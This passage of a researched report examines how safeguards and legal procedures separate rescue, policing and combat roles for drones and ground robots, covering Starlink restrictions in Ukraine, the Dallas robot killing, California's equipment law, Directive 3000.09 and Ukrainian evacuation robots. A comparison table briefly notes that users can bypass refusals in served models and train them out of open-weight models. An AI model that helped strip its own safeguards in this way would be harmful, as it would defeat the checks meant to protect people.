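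Soldiers in different places reported different effects from the cut-off. A mortar commander near Huliaipole told the American think tank CEPA that the Russians had been slowed for at least a month. A soldier near Vovchansk, further north, noticed no major change and said the Russians had become very active with fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable and need no radio link. Russia's deputy defence minister denied that the cut-off had affected drone units at all, and pro-war Russian bloggers dismissed his statement as stale public relations.

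The strongest evidence of the cut-off's effect is that long-range drones steered by a pilot over satellite internet became rare almost at once. The evidence that the cut-off led to territorial gains is much weaker.

#### What it cost Ukrainian users

The emergency speed limit also affected Ukrainian units. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who was advising Fedorov, apologised to them and called the measure temporary, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*. Registration caused more trouble. Many units had bought terminals with their own money, and one soldier estimated that half the equipment was "off the books". Earlier attempts to collect terminal data had stalled because soldiers feared that commanders would take the terminals away. When the list came into force, some unregistered Ukrainian military terminals also lost their connection.

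OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* reports Beskrestnov's view that the change caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, because the vast majority of users had managed to register. He was responsible for the issue at the ministry, so he had an interest in the scheme's success, though he had also been frank about its early failures.

#### What Russia did next

Some Russian units tried to get back onto the network by paying residents of Ukraine to register terminals under Ukrainian names. A Ukrainian government body said that people in Russia were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers posed as a registration service and collected the positions of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation.

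Other units found substitutes. On 9 February, a week after Fedorov announced the list, Beskrestnov reported mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's Yamal and Express satellites. Soldiers complained that the terminals were slow, expensive and easily knocked out of alignment by wind, and a Ukrainian expert told The Insider that the large dishes often gave away the location of command posts. Some troops went back to field telephones. Drone crews relied more on mesh networks, in which each drone relays the signal to the next. In the Zaporizhzhia direction, Russian forces flew fewer FPV strikes and began dropping more glide bombs, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman quoted by the Institute for the Study of War. Glide bombs are far heavier than FPV drones, so civilians near the front may not have been any safer.

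Ukrainian estimates gave Russia about six months to adapt. In August, just over six months later, Aris reported that Russia had roughly 40 satellites of its own network, Rassvet, in orbit. Beskrestnov thought continuous coverage would need 200 to 250. Russia could get some military use from the satellites sooner by concentrating them over Ukraine. No change to a terminal had restored what Russia lost in February. Russia had to borrow an approved identity or build another network, and both are much harder than getting around DJI's geofence.

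#### Speed and identity, not purpose

The February limits depended on a terminal's speed and whose name was on the account, not on what the machine was doing. Russia's BM-35 strike drone flies at 150 to 200 km/h and its other reconnaissance drones at 40 to 60 km/h, according to a Russian military blogger. A speed limit of 90 km/h therefore cut off the BM-35 but would have left a slow reconnaissance drone connected while it found targets for artillery. It would also have cut off a Ukrainian ambulance driving at 100 km/h with a terminal on its roof.

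The list of approved terminals distinguished between the two armies, as Ukraine intended, but not between roles. Approved Ukrainian terminals stayed online whether they served a strike crew or a field hospital. On the Russian side, robots that carried wounded men went offline along with everything else. In an analysis that Low (2026) quotes on his blog, the journalist Stefan Korshak thought the biggest tactical effect on the Russians was on their ground robots. Nearly all of those robots used Starlink, and both armies use ground robots mainly to bring supplies forward and casualties back. He concluded that a Russian soldier waiting for evacuation was probably worse off. This is one writer's inference, but The Insider also noted complaints from pro-Russian sources about disrupted supply runs by ground robots.

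### When the limit turned on Ukraine

CEPA's article on the February cut-off ended with a warning that Ukraine might one day face similar restrictions. Eight months later, on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones that used Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted service for military customers, began losing their link above about 160 kilometres an hour. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that Ukraine's forces had received no warning and that the change had disrupted several missions.

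NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026) found that the speed cap mainly hurt the army's medium-range attack drones, which have to reach high speed at launch. Some pilots lost their link for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. Small FPV drones, which have no satellite link, were unaffected, as were terminals in fixed positions. An Azov brigade officer said his unit had lost a little tempo and was working around it.

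The speed cap hurt air defence more. Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Ukrainian crews also use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into the jet-powered attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities and power plants. Those drones are too fast for an interceptor capped at 160. President Zelensky blamed the cap for Russian hits on electrical substations. He had good reason to press that point in public, but the Institute for the Study of War also expected the cap to put significantly more strain on Ukraine's other air defences. Drones attacking a Russian depot and drones defending a substation use the same link at similar speeds, so a speed cap that restrains the attack also weakens the defence.

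Nobody has publicly established who ordered the speed restrictions. Musk at first said that the US government decides how Ukraine may use Starshield. Donald Trump announced on 22 October that the restrictions were over. But a European official told the Associated Press that they were still in place and that Kyiv had not learned who imposed them or why, according to Meduza's *Starlink speed restrictions remain in place in Ukraine despite Trump's claim* (2026). Two days later Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) measured stable links at more than 400 kilometres an hour. Musk then wrote that his company had "simply enforced" its terms by closing a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes, as Zoria (2026) reported in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.

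*The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the cap had returned by 12 November, and Cook found it still in force four days later. Zelensky said SpaceX had denied any restriction and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe this.

Musk's later explanation comes closest to describing a real role boundary. SpaceX's terms, as Musk described them, restrict civilian Starlink by purpose, allowing communication but not lethal attacks. But the limit that Ukrainian crews encountered was on speed, and it applied to a service that SpaceX sells for military use. The company may have been unable to tell a flight's purpose from its side of the link, or purpose may not have been its real concern. At the time, Trump was demanding that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries, and Musk had publicly endorsed his position.

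Service-side control survives modification better than any other safeguard a supplier can apply because the supplier operates it, but this also shifts power from the user's commanders to the supplier and its government. October gave the clearest example so far of why an army would be reluctant to depend on robots that a foreign company can switch off. The control also affects only machines that need the service. A Starlink cap would not affect a quadcopter that uses its own radio link, whether it is searching a valley or attacking a trench.

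### Identification signals

DJI and most regulators have relied more on identifying drones than on blocking flights. The main system, Remote ID, requires a drone to broadcast an identifying signal, which DJI compares to a licence plate. DJI notes that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and instead chose Remote ID, automated flight approvals near airports and pilot training. Police who see a drone over a crowd can use the signal to look up its operator while it is still in the air, and can leave it alone if it belongs to the local mountain rescue team.

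The police in that case learn who is flying and infer the purpose from the operator's name. The inference fails when one organisation has several roles, such as a police force that uses the same drone to search for missing children and to watch demonstrations.

Anyone who builds or rebuilds a drone can leave out its identification transmitter. Checks by other people depend less on the owner's goodwill, because where almost every lawful drone broadcasts, one that doesn't deserves a closer look. This could work well over a Norwegian valley. It would fail at the front, where most drones have good reason not to broadcast, because a signal that leads police to a pilot could also lead artillery there. Residents of Kherson who hear a quadcopter would gain little from a rescue drone's signal unless they could receive it and trusted that an attacker could not imitate it.

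### The safeguards compared

In the table, "altering the machine" includes changing its software.

| Safeguard | Who controls it after the sale | Does altering the machine remove it? | Can it tell roles apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing in the drone | In practice, the owner | Yes | No, it depends on place |
| Refusals in a model on the supplier's servers | The supplier | No, but users may bypass them or change models | Partly, at a cost to helpful uses of force |
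| Refusals in an open-weight model | The owner | Yes | Partly, until someone trains them away |
| Guardrail program outside the model | Whoever controls the robot's computer | Retraining the model does not, deleting the program does | As well as its written rules allow |
| Sales contract or licence | The maker, towards the buyer who signed | No, but resale usually ends its hold | Yes in its wording, if the maker learns of a breach |
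| Export controls | Nobody, once the goods have left | They no longer apply in practice | By the use the buyer declares |
| Starlink speed limit | SpaceX, possibly under US government direction | No, the user needs another network | No, it depends on speed |
| Starlink list of approved terminals | SpaceX and the Ukrainian government | No, the user needs an approved account or another network | No, it depends on the account |
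| Remote ID | The owner has the transmitter, the authorities the receivers | Yes, though silence may attract attention | No, it gives the operator's identity |

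## Whether police and military procedures keep the roles apart

Once a police force or an army owns a robot, it controls most of the robot's built-in safeguards. Keeping the robot in one role then depends on the owner's procedures, such as a council vote, a legal review or a commander's signature. These procedures work only if a change of role triggers them, though supporters of the chain of command trust them. Under existing rules, the trigger is sometimes the machine itself, sometimes what it carries and sometimes how people use it.

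### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, a former Army reservist named Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas, then held out in a college building. He told negotiators that he wanted to kill more officers and that he had planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, asked his tactical team for a plan that would not send more people into the gunman's line of fire. Early the next morning, the team drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge towards Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him. Most accounts treat this as the first time American police deliberately killed someone with a robot.

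The department owned the robot to keep people away from explosives. The chief's approval was enough to change its role, because no rule dealt specifically with force delivered by robot. The general law on deadly force applied instead. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), American courts have asked whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable in the circumstances, and the tool is only one of those circumstances. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

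Brown's defenders point out that police could lawfully have shot Johnson, so using the robot reduced the danger to officers without affecting whether killing him was legal. But officers usually justify deadly force by the danger to themselves or to people nearby, and a robot removes much of the danger to themselves. If nobody else is in the room, police can often wait. Dallas is a poor test of this objection because Johnson had already killed five people and was threatening to kill more.

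A man alone behind a locked door who has not hurt anyone would be a harder case, and American police now send robots into standoffs of that kind. A Topeka police spokesman told The Wire China that the department's Unitree robots go in ahead of officers when, for example, a suspect has barricaded himself. If a commander wanted such a robot to use force, the law of reasonable force would mostly apply afterwards, as it did in Dallas.

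### San Francisco and California's equipment law

In California, giving a police robot a new role can require approval from elected officials. Assembly Bill 481, in force since January 2022, requires a police force to get its elected governing body to approve, in a public meeting, a written policy on military equipment. The law's definition of military equipment includes remotely piloted air and ground vehicles, armed or not, so it covers search drones as well as armoured cars. Police need approval before they buy or borrow such equipment, and before they use equipment they already own for a purpose, or in a manner, that the governing body has not approved. Each year the force reports how it used the equipment, and the governing body votes on whether to renew the policy.

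Within a year, the law required San Francisco's police to submit a policy on their robots. They had about a dozen working robots, none of them armed. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's elected Board of Supervisors, proposed a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force against anyone. The police department replaced it with permission to use them as deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. The department said it had no plans to fit guns to the robots but might send one in with explosives, as Dallas police had done.

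The board approved the policy on 29 November 2022 by eight votes to three. It added that officers first had to try other tactics or conclude that those would fail, and that only a few of the most senior commanders could give the order. Protests and national news coverage followed. On 6 December the board banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

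The same elected members gave opposite answers about the same robots a week apart, so the boundary does not seem firm. Still, the law required the police to write down a power that the Dallas police had assumed, and it required a vote on that power before any standoff began. Oakland's police had discussed a similar option that autumn, also while working on their equipment policy, and dropped it.

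However, the law does not forbid lethal robots, and another city could approve them without press coverage. The law's control over less dramatic changes depends on how precisely the policy describes each purpose. If a council has approved drones for "situational awareness", the police can use them to look for a lost child one day and watch a demonstration the next without further approval.

### What states have banned and what police are buying

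Other American rules restrict what a drone may carry. In 2015 North Dakota barred its police from arming drones with lethal weapons but still allowed less-lethal ones. Since 2018 federal law has prohibited flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without FAA authorisation. Both rules cover only aircraft, so neither would have applied to the robot in Dallas.

Boston Dynamics and the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported a 2023 Massachusetts bill that would have filled that gap. It would have prohibited making, selling or operating a robot with a mounted weapon, with exceptions that included the military and bomb disposal. It did not pass in the legislative session that ended in 2024. The bomb disposal exception is sensible, but it shows why the law should cover how robots are used as well as what they carry. Bomb squads destroy explosives with explosives, so the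 Dallas robot was carrying an ordinary load for such a machine, and the police departed from its normal use by sending it towards a person.

Police forces have meanwhile kept buying robots, and lower prices can reduce public oversight. Los Angeles acquired a Boston Dynamics robot for $277,918 in 2023, and the police had to take the purchase to the city council, where members debated it in public. Topeka paid $5,360 for its first Unitree robot in 2025, then bought two more at $4,625.50 each, according to The Wire China. All three together cost about a nineteenth as much as the Los Angeles robot. Many American cities let departments make purchases of that size without a council vote, so cheaper robots can escape council review without anyone intending it. California's law avoids this problem because it covers the type of equipment at any price.

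Police in Pullman, Washington, and Port St. Lucie, Florida, have also bought Unitree robots. Elad Inbar, whose Texas company RobotLab imports them, told The Wire China that most of his customers buy for research because "there is no set use case". A rule that applies when a robot's use changes is hard to enforce if the owner never settled on a use.

All the police robots The Wire China lists have four legs. Chinese companies showed humanoid robots for riot control and law enforcement at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, an entry in an OECD incident database. The entry is weak evidence because AI software wrote it, its explanation includes an unrelated passage about a robot shop assistant, and displaying robots at a trade fair does not show that anyone bought them. In the United States, the FCC's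 July ban on new foreign-made humanoids will probably delay police purchases of the cheapest models, although the reasons for the ban are unrelated to how police might use them.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Armies have an older procedure, the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own rules.

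The duty to review new weapons also covers modified equipment. A 2006 Red Cross guide to these reviews advises states to examine weapons they buy off the shelf and existing weapons they modify in a way that alters their function. On that reading, a camera drone becomes a new weapon when an army fits it with a munition, and the army should review it before troops use it. It is much less clear that the army must review the drone while it carries only a camera. Lawyers would disagree about whether a scouting drone that supplies targets is a "means of warfare".

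The government that wants a weapon also reviews it. States need not publish the results, and only a minority are known to have a regular process. Rapid change also makes review difficult. For much of 2024 the Ukrainian military accepted a new drone system roughly every two days, and crews at the front alter drones faster than any ministry could track.

Even a careful review could not have prevented the attacks in Kherson, because reviewers consider how an army would normally expect to use a weapon. A small drone that drops a munition on a trench can pass because soldiers can aim it at other soldiers. The Russian operators committed crimes by choosing civilians as targets, long after the review stage.

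### When Directive 3000.09 requires new approval

The Pentagon's rules on changed equipment are more detailed. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, classes a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may track them and steer itself toward them in the final approach. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

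Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will break off an attack or ask its operator for instructions if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended.

A weapon needs this approval if it is being made autonomous, or if it is an approved autonomous weapon that is being changed so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. They look at its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets and the countermeasures it is likely to face. For example, if they had approved a drone to hunt radars in open country, and an army unit wanted it to hunt trucks in towns, the drone would need two new approvals. Its airframe and warhead could stay the same, but its mission, surroundings and targets would all differ.

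This is close to a test for changes of role, since it covers the weapon's purpose as well as its parts. But it applies only to changes that "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, and the service that wants the weapon first judges whether to submit it. A working group advises on doubtful cases when a service asks.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with some systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects. Officials must record why a weapon is exempt, and lawyers must still review the purchase or modification of any weapon the directive covers. If the US military used the guidance modules now common in Ukraine, they would count as semi-autonomous, since a soldier picks the target before the software takes over.

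Another gap is that the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The US Army therefore did not need fielding approval for its 2024 trial in Saudi Arabia of a Ghost robot with an AI-assisted rifle, however autonomous the turret was. This exemption is reasonable for a trial on a range with stationary targets, but it also allows an army to build and demonstrate an armed robot well before the final review.

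#### When the only barrier is policy

Some weapons can already pick their own targets, and only doctrine and policy keep armies using them as semi-autonomous weapons, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a summer 2026 article in Just Security. The article's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack.

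An army could stop asking the operator for approval without changing the hardware. The directive requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would need senior approval without getting that approval. But the commanders who enforce this rule may themselves want the change. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review.

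Outsiders can't tell how well this works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or officials had waived the requirement. In 2023 the Pentagon told reporters it could not discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

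#### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version. Officials may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it.

The memorandum also weakens the makers' side of the argument. It orders national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Boston Dynamics reserves that right over Spot. An army has good reason to refuse such terms, as Ukraine's trouble with Starshield showed four months later, but without them, keeping the roles apart depends more on the Pentagon's own procedures, which officials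 are rewriting.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if it compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment over force. Congress was drafting its own rules at the time. A Senate committee approved fairly specific ones, while a sparser House version instructed the Pentagon to update the directive and left it more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Neither version was law in June, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

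### The UN talks after November 2026

A treaty could bind armies that have no equivalent of the directive. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate such a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to stop the rest of its 128 parties, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

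The conference instead told its expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views can be right, because the group now has a text to write, but the states that blocked a treaty this time can block it again in 2028.

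Many states support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, though perhaps fewer than the 98 that campaigners count. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* midway through the conference, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Even a strong text would not cover most changes of role, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons and the convention deals with armed conflict. The convention would not apply to a police force that armed a remotely driven robot, which is one reason rights groups want rules that also apply in peacetime.

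### Where a change of role passes no checkpoint

The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who decides | When | What triggers it | A change of role it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on deadly force, as in Dallas | Officers, then prosecutors and courts | Mostly afterwards | The use | A move from rescue to surveillance |
| California's AB 481 | An elected body | Before purchase, before an unapproved use and yearly | The machine, then the use | Any change within a broadly worded policy |
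| North Dakota's drone law | The legislature | In advance | The payload | Less-lethal weapons and ground robots |
| Article 36 | The state's own reviewers | Before adopting a new or altered weapon | The weapon and its expected use | Unarmed scouting, on a narrow reading |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Three senior officials | Before development and before fielding | A weapon that selects its own targets, or a substantial change to one | Unarmed scouting, and weapons whose operator picks the target |
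| Possible UN instrument | States together | After drafting ends in 2028 | Probably autonomy in a weapon | Police use and remotely controlled weapons |

Suppose an American army unit uses a quadcopter with a thermal camera to find families on rooftops after a flood. A week later, the unit takes it abroad and uses it to find enemy positions for artillery. The drone now helps to kill people, but the directive doesn't apply because it is still an unarmed platform. If the unit then fits a munition that the operator releases by hand, the drone becomes a weapon and should get a legal review. It needs approval from three senior officials only if somebody installs software that picks the targets.

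The checks therefore come late. The move from rescue to scouting does the most to change what happens to the people under the drone, yet it needs only an order. The directive also requires no check when a drone returns to rescue work, so a drone sent to the next flood may still have its battlefield detection settings.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 would be a different obstacle to lending the drone to the police for a manhunt. It generally forbids federal troops to enforce domestic law, except where Congress has authorised it. The Act does not mention drones, but it separates army from police better than most rules written for robots because it depends on who is acting and for what purpose. It does not help when a police force that owns the drone decides to use it for a different purpose.

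Defenders of the chain of command reply that requiring a form for every change of role would be absurd. A helicopter crew can carry supplies in the morning and wounded soldiers in the afternoon without a committee's approval, and the people who give the orders remain responsible throughout. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates a weapon it covers to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and commanders must use weapons in keeping with their design, testing and training. Brown answered publicly for his decision in Dallas and said he would make it again. A rule against robots using force might have led to another officer's death that night.

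This reply is strongest when everyone knows who made the decision. Brown spoke on camera the next morning, and a grand jury could examine what his officers had done. The reply is weaker when the decision is split between people and software. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before they arrive. If the swarm then searches for the individual tanks and breaks the law of war while doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

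Accountability also requires someone to check compliance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included work on target recognition and on seeing through camouflage, the ability that rescue detectors most lack. The office could check these projects because they have budgets, managers and documents. A unit that switches a camera drone from finding flood victims to finding artillery targets does not start a new project, and Directive 3000.09 does not require it to record the change.

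## What happens to rescue when the same robots fight

A Ukrainian ground robot carried mines to soldiers in Pokrovsk. At the unloading point, its operator saw a man badly wounded by an FPV drone. A comrade gave him first aid and loaded him onto the robot, which took him out to medics, according to *Cars No Longer Drive on This Road* (January 2026), a report from the Ukrainian military's news service, ArmyInform.

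Nobody had to approve the robot's change of role, and few people would have wanted the man to wait for approval. But a Russian drone pilot who had watched the robot arrive with mines had no obvious reason to treat it differently when it left with the man. Ukraine now uses ground robots to supply, rescue and attack on a very large scale, so the effects on rescue are easier to see there than anywhere else.

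### How Ukraine uses its ground robots

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 20 August. By the end of October it was over 171,000, according to the ministry's figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives*, so September and October must have averaged about 30,000 missions each. These counts do not measure how many robots arrived or how many people they carried.

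Most of the robots' work is transport. Large trucks can no longer get near the front, so soldiers used to move supplies onto pickups, then onto motorcycles, and then carry them on foot. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own robot battalion, monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. About 95 percent of the brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. The brigade told an interviewer that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers.

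One brigade may not be typical. In 2025 an officer responsible for developing such systems in Ukraine's ground forces said supply and evacuation together made up 47 percent of missions, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). The two figures cover different units and years, and the officer may have sorted missions differently.

The figure of 19 in 20 offers limited reassurance about rescue because it counts missions that carried ammunition together with those that evacuated casualties. The enemy may lawfully attack a robot that carries shells, even if it never fires one. Neither estimate separates the two kinds of mission.

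Combat missions are rare for these robots. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted aiming to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and opened fire. ArmyInform's *The architecture of the future battlefield* (2025) describes another attack, in which operators from Ukraine's K-2 brigade drove a robot up to a group of Russian soldiers and detonated its explosive charge, killing one and wounding another. It adds that one robot may haul supplies, evacuate casualties, clear obstacles and attack within a month. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers. Russian drones defeated them, but Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

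### MAUL and the 33-day rescue

Some Ukrainian robots exist mainly to move wounded people. MAUL, a four-wheeled vehicle with a petrol engine, began with a request from the First Separate Medical Battalion, which needed a way to fetch casualties from places too dangerous for its crews. It carries one person in an armoured capsule with three restraining straps and a camera that lets medics watch the patient. It is only 62 centimetres high. *MAUL*, an article on a military medicine site, gives these details and compares the capsule to a coffin.

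In ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025), a squad leader in the battalion said MAUL was designed this way because a conventional evacuation vehicle puts a crew of four at risk. A MAUL mission takes three to six people, but all of them stay out of the danger zone.

In autumn 2025 the battalion used MAUL in a rescue it called Operation HVER. A badly wounded soldier with a tourniquet on had been lying for 33 days in a settlement that Russian forces controlled. Six robots went to fetch him and none came back. Mines destroyed some, FPV drones burned others, and Russian soldiers shot some at close range. Four of the six belonged to neighbouring units, according to a battalion statement reproduced in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*.

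The seventh robot, a MAUL, reached the wounded soldier. A mine damaged one of its wheels, and it drove 37 of the mission's 64 kilometres with the damaged wheel. On the way back a Russian drone dropped a munition on it, but the capsule protected the man inside. The trip took 5 hours and 58 minutes, and the soldier survived (dev.ua, *MAUL IRC with armored capsule successfully evacuated wounded Ukrainian soldier*). In January 2026 the battalion helped another brigade bring back a soldier who was effectively behind Russian lines, and succeeded on the eleventh attempt (Militarnyi, *UGV MAUL with Armored Capsule Rescued Wounded Soldier*).

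Even MAUL was not designed only for rescue. Its manufacturer, AIDronesUA, describes it as a multifunctional platform that can carry a remote-controlled weapon station. Ukraine's state fundraising platform, UNITED24 (2026), presents it to donors only as a casualty evacuation robot. Both descriptions are accurate, but donors may not know that the robot can be armed.

### Cargo robots that carry people

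Cargo robots also evacuate people, often because one happens to be nearby. In September 2025, FPV drones destroyed a pickup carrying paratroopers near Kupiansk and wounded several of them, one severely. Operators sent a nearby supply robot to the wreck once it had finished its delivery, and the paratroopers loaded the severely wounded man onto it. The brigade said that a delay of 10 to 15 minutes could have made it impossible to save him, according to *Ground Robotic Complex Saves Life of 77th Air Assault Brigade Soldier* (2025), published on a Ukrainian military site.

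Other units plan supply and evacuation as one trip. A Zmiy-500 robot took food, fuel and water to an infantry position and brought back a soldier with a severe leg injury on a 34-kilometre route (UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Zmiy-500 ground drone rescues wounded soldier after 21-mile war zone mission*).

Civilians have benefited too. On 25 April 2026, a robot from the 3rd Army Corps caught up with a 77-year-old woman who had walked for hours through contested ground near Lyman. It carried a blanket painted with the words "Grandma, get on!" Reconnaissance crews had reported so many Russian drones overhead that a conventional evacuation was too risky, according to Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026).

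In September, after a Russian FPV drone had hit a house, the K-2 brigade sent a robot that normally hauls ammunition to carry out the wounded civilians. According to *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026), the brigade's soldiers walked the entire route to shield them. The same brigade had used a robot to carry a bomb to Russian soldiers.

A cargo robot is much less safe than MAUL for evacuating the wounded, because the blast that a passenger in MAUL's capsule survived would probably kill somebody lying on an open platform. Even so, Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line* reports that Colonel Maksym Golubok, who commands Khartiia, a National Guard brigade, said robots should eventually replace people completely in logistics and evacuation. Manufacturers are building larger robots that can do either job. In November 2026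 a National Guard regiment showed one the size of a car that can haul 1.5 tons or evacuate three wounded soldiers at once (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger*).

### Attacks on evacuation robots

In August 2026, Maksym Shtrul, a company commander in the First Separate Medical Battalion, described a mission to evacuate a soldier. About 15 Russian FPV drones attacked the robot as it crossed open ground, he said, and artillery also fired on it. He recalled an early operation that took around four robots to bring out one man.

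The capsule doesn't always get a casualty home. In one mission, an FPV drone hit MAUL after it had carried a wounded man four kilometres. He had no new injuries, but the robot could not finish the trip and a neighbouring unit had to get him out of it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone rescue mission hit mid-operation*. In a case the military made public on 16 August 2026, a drone hit a robot on its way to two badly wounded soldiers, and the robot stopped in the open. Their company commander then drove into the danger zone in an unarmoured pickup, without body armour, and brought them out, Euromaidan Press reported.

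It is much harder to establish whether the Russian pilots knew what they were attacking. Shtrul said Russian forces try to hit anything that moves, and that it would be inaccurate to say they systematically hunt ground robots (Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*). His caution is believable because he had every reason to accuse them of more. The accounts of attacks on evacuation robots come from Ukrainian units, which do not know what the attacker saw on his screen. In Kherson, by contrast, UN investigators had hundreds of videos in which the drone pilot could plainly see a civilian.

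Operation HVER shows how hard it would be to infer whether soldiers knew that a robot was on a rescue mission. Russian soldiers who saw one robot after another come to the same place over several weeks might have guessed that somebody there needed rescuing, but they might equally have thought that the Ukrainians were trying to resupply a hidden position.

A soldier who deliberately attacks a medical vehicle commits a war crime, but one who honestly mistakes it for a supply vehicle may not. If the same robot models do both jobs, more attackers will make that mistake, and more of those who knew the vehicle was medical will be able to claim that they made it.

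### How a vehicle gains and loses medical protection

The law of war protects the vehicle and the people in it separately. The rules on vehicles come mainly from the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I. *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (Gillard, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, explains how these rules work.

A medical transport is any vehicle, military or civilian, "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and under the control of a competent authority of one of the warring parties. For an army vehicle, that authority is the relevant branch of the armed forces. The authority must control the vehicle when assigning it and throughout its operation, so that somebody is responsible for preventing misuse.

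A vehicle assigned exclusively to medical transport may carry only the wounded and sick, medical staff, and medical equipment or supplies while the assignment lasts. The assignment can be temporary, so a truck that carried shells last month can be a medical transport today.

The word matters because the rule requires the enemy to let an opponent's vehicle pass unharmed, even though some of its passengers will return to the fighting. Few armies would accept that if the vehicle might also be carrying grenades.

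A vehicle that qualifies can still lose its protection if somebody uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian work. The treaties do not define the phrase, but Gillard takes it to cover any military use. Examples include firing from the vehicle and using it to move ammunition or able-bodied fighters. A vehicle does not lose its protection by carrying wounded soldiers, or small arms that medics have taken from them and not yet handed in. Medical staff may also have light personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients.

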